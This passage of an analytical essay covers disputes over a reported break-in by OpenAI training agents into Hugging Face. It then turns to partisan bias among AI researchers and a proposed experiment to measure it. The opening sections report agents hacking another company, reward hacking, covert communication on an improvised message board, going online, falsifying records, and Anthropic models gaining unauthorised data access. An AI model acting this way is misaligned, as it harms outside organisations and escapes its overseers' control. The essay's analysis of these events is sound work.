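OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in "an outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of events, in a passage quoted by *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review on LessWrong. The reviewer replies that the combination was not a coincidence, because the causes produced one another, and that it won't stay rare. OpenAI's own evidence gives this objection some support. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means), in a heading, as a common problem in training and evaluation, and OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during training. Even so, common tendencies may only rarely combine into an attack on another company, so OpenAI could still be right that the incident as a whole was an outlier.

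Outsiders can't settle this with the evidence they have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a company's planned remedies would work. The break-in's investigators had no mandate to examine either question. Until someone does, people have to rely on their prior beliefs about how models behave and how far to trust OpenAI.

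Several people who write about software or security read the incident mainly as a failure of containment. Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) compared it to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed inadequate controls. Schneier and Raghavan's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) described it as an experiment that had escaped the lab. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, called it a human failure to control the agents. This reading follows profession more closely than camp, since security professionals tend to ask which control failed.

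It also affects how much anyone should learn from the incident. Suppose two readers both start by giving a 10 percent chance to the claim that today's models will cause serious incidents even at companies that take good precautions. They agree that an incident like this had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true. The first reader thinks OpenAI's precautions were about as good as anyone's, so she would have given the incident a probability of only 0.1 if the claim were false. The second thinks the precautions were so poor that he would have given it 0.6.

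| Reader's view of OpenAI's precautions | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as good as anyone's | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 10% | 50% |
| Poor | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 10% | about 14% |

The figures are invented, but they show how two people with the same prior belief and no camp to defend could end up far apart. The second reader has some evidence for his low opinion. OpenAI acknowledged that as early as May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and getting online, but that the leaders who dealt with a security problem in July didn't know the board existed.

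#### Did anything "go rogue"?

Some of the disagreement was about wording. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) called the incident an early example of an AI system that had "gone rogue", because no human knew of or approved the intrusion, but added that the agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?* (2026) put the phrase in quotation marks and collected examples of alarmed news coverage. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objected to talk of "1,200 agents" because it could suggest 1,200 independent systems rather than one model run 1,200 times. The investigators' report shows that at least two models took part, but the objection is otherwise fair. A reader could be reassured that fewer separate systems went wrong, or worried that copies of a model share its faults.

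Platformer's columnist also described hostile replies on the social network Bluesky. Some people called the incident a marketing stunt, others said that software has no intentions, and others said that the model had merely imitated hacker stories in its training data. Anyone who already distrusted AI companies would find the marketing claim plausible. Group loyalty could also encourage people to make that claim on a network where, by the columnist's account, users are hostile to those with unpopular views. He answered that the risk of an uncontrollable model attacking other companies outweighs any publicity it brings. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which gives readers a reason to look for bias, although his argument doesn't depend on that relationship.

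Commercial interest is easiest to see in the policy conclusions that companies drew from the incident. Hugging Face had defended itself with Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, because the leading American models were too restricted to help. Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools and led a letter in defence of open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has lobbied for restrictions on open ones, didn't sign the letter. But Willison, who doesn't sell chips, had already argued that unequal access to models was hurting defenders, so the argument may be correct even though Nvidia benefits from it.

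Lab affiliation alone doesn't explain Anthropic's response to the break-in. Anthropic could have presented the incident as a rival's carelessness, but Fowler reports that it checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Disclosing these cases damaged Anthropic's image as the careful company, but also supported its long-standing argument that the whole industry needs rules.

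### Supporting the same policy for different reasons

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who run competing labs, endorsed the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This suggests that lab leaders don't simply oppose their rivals.

But people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the evidence. Several sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe was far too high, so they could support a slowdown alongside someone who puts the risk at 50 percent. Others might support it because they fear cyberattacks, lawsuits or a public backlash. A company also loses less if everyone slows down than if it slows down alone. OpenAI had already said it would pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards required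 it, so it had a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

People who disagree about policy may still agree about the evidence. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He evidently took some of the dangers seriously and thought companies could deal with them individually. Musk sides with different people on different subjects. In July he answered Nvidia's defence of open models with "Jensen is right", and in September he answered Amodei with "Dario is right". The two positions are compatible, but someone who thought of Musk as a "doomer" or an "accelerationist" would expect only one of them.

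### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton moved against the interests of both his employer and his profession. He left Google in 2023 and told The New York Times that he had once expected AI to be 30 to 50 years or more from surpassing people, but no longer did. He attributed the change to what recent systems could do, as someone responding to evidence would. But he also had less to lose than most researchers, so the *s* in Kahan's argument was small for him. He was 75 and famous, and he didn't need another job in the industry.

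Altman's views have moved in both directions, but his company's commercial situation also changed each time, so we can learn little from his case about why people change their minds. Some people have become less worried about AI. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, a few concerned participants lowered their risk estimates because policymakers and the public had started paying attention. That attention is a reason to expect a better response to the danger, but it isn't evidence that the models themselves are safer.

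Cotra has given the most detailed account of changing her mind about a result. She had expected a handful of agents that escaped separately, no real conversation between them and a plan to steal answers. She hadn't expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks to help others, or to make sophisticated attempts to falsify records. The investigation proved her wrong on all five points, and each correction made her more worried. She already expected rapid advances in AI, so these changes reinforced her existing view and did little to harm her standing with anyone who shared it. Her account would be stronger evidence against identity-protective cognition if she had found the incident less serious than she expected and said so. She also published her list of expectations after the investigation, so readers have to trust her memory of what she believed before it.

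## What experiment would decide the matter, and what could reduce the bias?

An experiment could test whether loyalty affects AI researchers' judgments by randomly varying which camp a result's author belongs to and whether the reader's allies will see the reader's verdict. A reader who merely distrusts the author should give the same verdict in private and in public, while one worried about her standing might not. The study would need at least hundreds of researchers, and some outcomes would still be ambiguous. But some ways of reducing bias are worth trying whatever the study finds, because they should reduce bias from prior beliefs as well as from loyalty.

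### Two authors and two audiences

A few weeks beforehand, participants would fill in a survey about AI risk, whom they regard as allies, and how much those people's respect matters to them. The surveys of AI researchers described earlier didn't measure the last two. Researchers who belong to no camp could serve as a comparison group outside the main sample.

In the experiment, participants first read a claim and the plan of a real test, without the result or the author's name. The claim might be that a certain model is inclined to deceive its testers, and the test might consist of 100 runs. Each participant estimates how probable the claim is, how probable it is that the model would deceive its testers in ten or more runs if the claim is true, and how probable that result is if the claim is false. Suppose Daniel answers 10 percent, 60 percent and 20 percent. His likelihood ratio is 60/20,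 or 3, so if the model does deceive its testers in ten or more runs, he should raise his estimate of the claim's probability to 25 percent.

Daniel then learns who ran the test and that the model deceived the testers in 12 runs. He rates the method and gives a new estimate. If he says 12 percent, he has used a ratio of about 1.2 instead of the 3 he stated in advance. His prior belief about the model can't explain the shortfall, because the calculation already includes it. But he may have updated less because he distrusts the author.

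The experimenters would therefore tell a random half of the participants that the author belongs to their own camp, and tell the rest that the author belongs to the rival one. Within each group, they would tell a random half that members of their own camp will see their verdict with their name on it, and tell the others that only the experimenters will see it.

The audience has to come from the participant's own camp, because people might try to look impartial in front of a mixed one. Any audience might also make people read more carefully, which could reduce the bias and partly cancel the effect of loyalty.

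Experts sometimes suffer socially for their findings. Javdani and Chang quote the economist David Card, who found that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment. He later gave up the subject, partly because "it cost me a lot of friends", some of whom thought he had betrayed economics.

The experimenters would compare how much better participants rate the paper when they think an ally wrote it. With invented figures, measured in standard deviations of the ratings, the possible outcomes look like this:

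| What affects the ratings | Advantage of an ally's paper in private | Advantage when allies are watching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the other camp | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Concern for standing, only when watched | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Concern for standing that has become a habit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Statisticians call the figure in the last column an interaction. If it is clearly above zero, distrust can't be the whole explanation. If it is zero, the experiment can't distinguish distrust from loyalty so habitual that it continues in private. The attachment question might help a little, since habitual loyalty should be stronger in people who care more about their allies' respect. But such people may also trust their allies more.

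A positive result could also come from expressive responding, where participants give answers that support their camp without believing them. To check for this, the experimenters could privately ask all participants afterwards to predict what an independent team would find if it repeated the test, and pay them for accurate predictions.

### How many researchers would it take?

The calculation starts from the uncertainty in the interaction. The design has four groups, or cells. With *n* people in each, the variance of each group's average is 1/*n*, in units where the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The interaction combines four averages, so its variance is 4/*n* and its standard error is 2/√*n*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent significance level, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For an interaction of 0.3,

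0.3 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*, so √*n* ≈ 18.7 and *n* ≈ 350.

That makes about 1,400 people in all.

An interaction of 0.3 would be large, though. Javdani and Chang found that replacing a mainstream economist's name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If AI researchers responded to names about as strongly in private, being watched would have to more than double the effect to produce an interaction that large. Detecting an interaction half that size would take four times as many people, or about 5,600. So even if a study of 1,400 people detected no interaction, a moderate effect of loyalty would still be quite possible.

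Even 1,400 would be hard to find. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, so the experimenters might have to invite 14,000 researchers, or 28,000 if half of those who replied belonged to no camp. Recruiting enough may still be possible, because 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about catastrophe in 2023, and Javdani and Chang recruited 2,425 economists. But AI researchers who volunteer may be less partisan than those who don't. People might also drop out if they learn that their allies will see their answers, so the experimenters should get everyone's consent to that possibility before assigning groups.

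The experiment would need fewer people if each participant judged two papers, one apparently from each camp. Some people give high ratings to everything, and comparing a person's two ratings removes that variation. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the study would need about 175 people for each audience, or 350 in all. With 1,400 people it could detect an interaction of 0.15. But someone who sees a paper from each camp may guess the purpose and try to look fair. The economists each judged 15 statements, which made the pattern harder to spot, though reading 15 technical papers would take too long.

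A version with no author's name would show whether people favour their allies or mark down their rivals. Among the economists, removing a mainstream name lowered agreement by more than a third of a standard deviation. Javdani and Chang attribute that drop mainly to deference to authority, and the effect of changing the name mainly to ideology. But each additional version would need hundreds more people, so the version with no name may be better left for a second study.

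### Using real papers without false names

AI researchers follow one another's work closely, and many would recognise a well-known paper or look it up. The experimenters could exclude anyone who recognised it, but people shown the paper under a false name might be more likely to notice something wrong, so the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. An unpublished result would be safer, but it would have to be one that either camp might plausibly have reported, because an alarming paper from a well-known accelerationist would surprise readers enough to change how much weight they gave it.

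A false name raises ethical problems too. The person named could lose credit for good work or take the blame for bad work, and AI is a small enough field that the false attribution would spread. Participants who discovered the trick might trust the next survey less. An invented author would protect real people's reputations but still mislead participants.

The experimenters could avoid most of this by asking one researcher from each camp to run the test together. Each version would then name only one of them as a member of the team behind the paper, which is true but incomplete. Participants would learn both names at the end and could withdraw their verdicts before any colleague saw them. Without that option, the study could damage friendships.

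### Trying to make readers less defensive

The next few remedies were tested on students or the general public, so the results are at best a guide to what might work on AI researchers.

Self-affirmation means reminding people of something they value about themselves before they read an unwelcome argument. The theory is that giving up a cherished belief threatens a person's self-worth, and that the threat matters less to someone who feels secure about something else, such as being a good friend. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tested this on students with strong views about the death penalty. In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants wrote about times when a trait they valued, such as a sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed what they had eaten and drunk in the past two days. Everyone then read an invented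 scientific report that attacked their own view, and those who had written about the valued trait found it more persuasive.

Later tests were much less encouraging. Eight research teams ran 11 experiments on political subjects, including factual beliefs, conspiracy theories and feelings about the other party, the largest with 3,799 participants. Among the people whom self-affirmation should have helped most, the pooled effect was zero, and the margin of error ruled out an average benefit of much more than 1 percent of the scale. The teams adapted the earlier procedures, so the exercise could still work under conditions they didn't reproduce.

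Self-affirmation also seems poorly suited to the problem in AI. Writing about his sense of humour might make Daniel feel better about himself, but it wouldn't change how his friends react if he takes an alarming result seriously.

Another simple remedy is to ask people to explain how a policy works. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more moderate after trying to do so. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports that three preregistered attempts to repeat this finding failed. It may still be useful to ask a doomer exactly how AI would escape human control, or an accelerationist exactly how people would keep control of it, but there is little reason to expect that answering will make either of them more moderate.

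### Messengers from one's own side

People are more willing to listen to someone who shares their values. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 1,538 American adults during the dispute over vaccinating schoolgirls. Some participants read no arguments, some read one argument for vaccination and one against it, and some read the same two arguments attributed to invented professors. Each professor had a photograph and a list of books that suggested his values, such as *The War on American Manhood* or *People Before Profit!*. The researchers matched professors with arguments at random.

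Participants then rated the vaccine's risks and benefits. The table gives estimates from a statistical model for the two groups that differed most, on a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more concern about risk.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, without authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
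| Each group's ally argued for the view it already favoured | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both authors were equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Each group's ally argued for the opposite view | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

Balanced arguments alone widened the gap, and familiar messengers seemed to widen it further. When the messengers changed sides, the gap almost disappeared. This large effect could reflect honest trust as well as loyalty.

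A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate beliefs. When their ally argued against vaccination, egalitarian communitarians became more worried about a vaccine that the Food and Drug Administration had certified as safe. An accelerationist who warns about a model could likewise persuade other accelerationists whether or not the warning is correct.

Kahan and colleagues advise against staging such reversals, because people who suspect manipulation may take it as a sign that the argument is weak. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered vaccination for schoolgirls, and observers thought opposition on the right might be easing. Then the public learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. An AI company that paid a well-known sceptic to endorse its safety claims would run the same risk.

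They prefer debates in which people with varied values sincerely argue on each side. The model's estimate for evenly matched authors suggests that such debates would help less than a reversal, but they are more honest. In AI, such a debate would include accelerationists who are worried about a particular result and safety researchers who aren't, if there are any, and let each explain why.

### Simpler data

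Making results easier to read can reduce bias, at least when the difficulty lies in the arithmetic. In the British experiments about Muslim prayer rooms, printing percentages in the table reduced the bias much more than adding a paragraph that explained the calculation. The percentages also raised overall accuracy from 51 to 72 percent, while the paragraph raised it from 53 to 63 percent. Many participants probably skipped the paragraph, whereas the printed percentages were hard to miss.

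A clearer report could settle part of an argument even among AI researchers, who don't need help with percentages. If the laboratory ran its test with and without the instruction to reach the goal no matter what, and printed the two rates side by side, Ruth and Daniel could both see how much the instruction mattered, though they might still disagree about which version was more realistic.

### Judging the method first

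In results-blind review, reviewers judge a study's question and method before they know what it found. The Norwegian researchers who gave a study's design higher marks when they liked its conclusion couldn't have done so without seeing that conclusion. Results-blind review would block this bias whether it came from loyalty or from prior beliefs. This is a good reason to expect it to help, but the benefit is inferred from how the bias works and hasn't been measured among AI researchers.

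Ruth and Daniel would have to decide whether the instructions were fair before either knew how the model had behaved. Daniel could still reject the test as contrived, but then he couldn't cite it as good news if the model turned out to be honest.

In a blind review, reviewers may still guess the result from the laboratory's name, so the name should be hidden too. Some faults can be found only in the results. For example, reviewers may learn from the logs that the model had detected that it was being tested. They should be free to raise such problems later, as long as they say which objections they made before seeing the result and which they made afterwards. A laboratory about to release a model may also not want to wait for reviewers to approve a test.

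### Writing down what each outcome would show

Researchers can also commit themselves in advance to what each possible result would mean. With his stated probabilities, Daniel expects the alarming result with probability

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

It would raise his estimate from 10 to 25 percent, and a reassuring result would lower it to about 5 percent. Averaged over the two outcomes, his estimate stays where it started:

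0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% ≈ 10%.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect a test to move her estimate in one direction on average, because she should then have moved it already. If Daniel wrote that a reassuring result would lower his estimate to 5 percent and an alarming one would leave it at 10 percent, his figures would be inconsistent, and he could see that before anyone ran the test. Ruth would be making the same mistake if she planned to count only the alarming results.

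This remedy has come closest to a real trial among people who work on AI. In the forecasters' adversarial collaboration, participants wrote down how much different future findings would change their minds. But only some participants were AI experts, and the exercise didn't test whether they would keep to what they had written. A dated list of expectations written beforehand would also have strengthened Cotra's account of the Hugging Face break-in.

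The proposed experiment could also test the remedy. People who state a likelihood ratio in advance may be more careful to stick to it, which would hide some of the bias the experiment is meant to measure. If a random half of the participants weren't asked for a ratio in advance, the experimenters could see whether the other half treated allies' and rivals' papers more equally. They could use the same 1,400 people, since every participant would count in both comparisons.

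Test results often include details nobody expected, so researchers are sometimes right to depart from their written predictions. A researcher who does so should explain why, and her colleagues can check whether her exceptions always favour the same side.

### Would milder language hide the disagreement?

Some people will object that efforts to calm the argument could hide a disagreement the public needs to know about. Suppose Ruth and Daniel issue a joint statement that advanced models "sometimes behave unexpectedly". Both can sign it, but a regulator who reads it won't learn that Ruth thinks the model is probably inclined to deceive people and Daniel thinks it probably isn't, so she would have learned more from an open quarrel.

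The objection is right about vague language, but insults are vague too. A regulator who hears "doomer" doesn't learn what Ruth expects to happen or how sure she is. If Ruth writes that she puts the probability at 82 percent, Daniel writes that he puts it at 25, and each names the test result that would change their mind, they can be polite without hiding what they think.

Strong words are sometimes accurate, and these remedies don't require anyone to soften them. A researcher who believes her company is about to release a dangerous model should say so. She and the colleagues who disagree with her can argue about it without calling each other shills or cultists.
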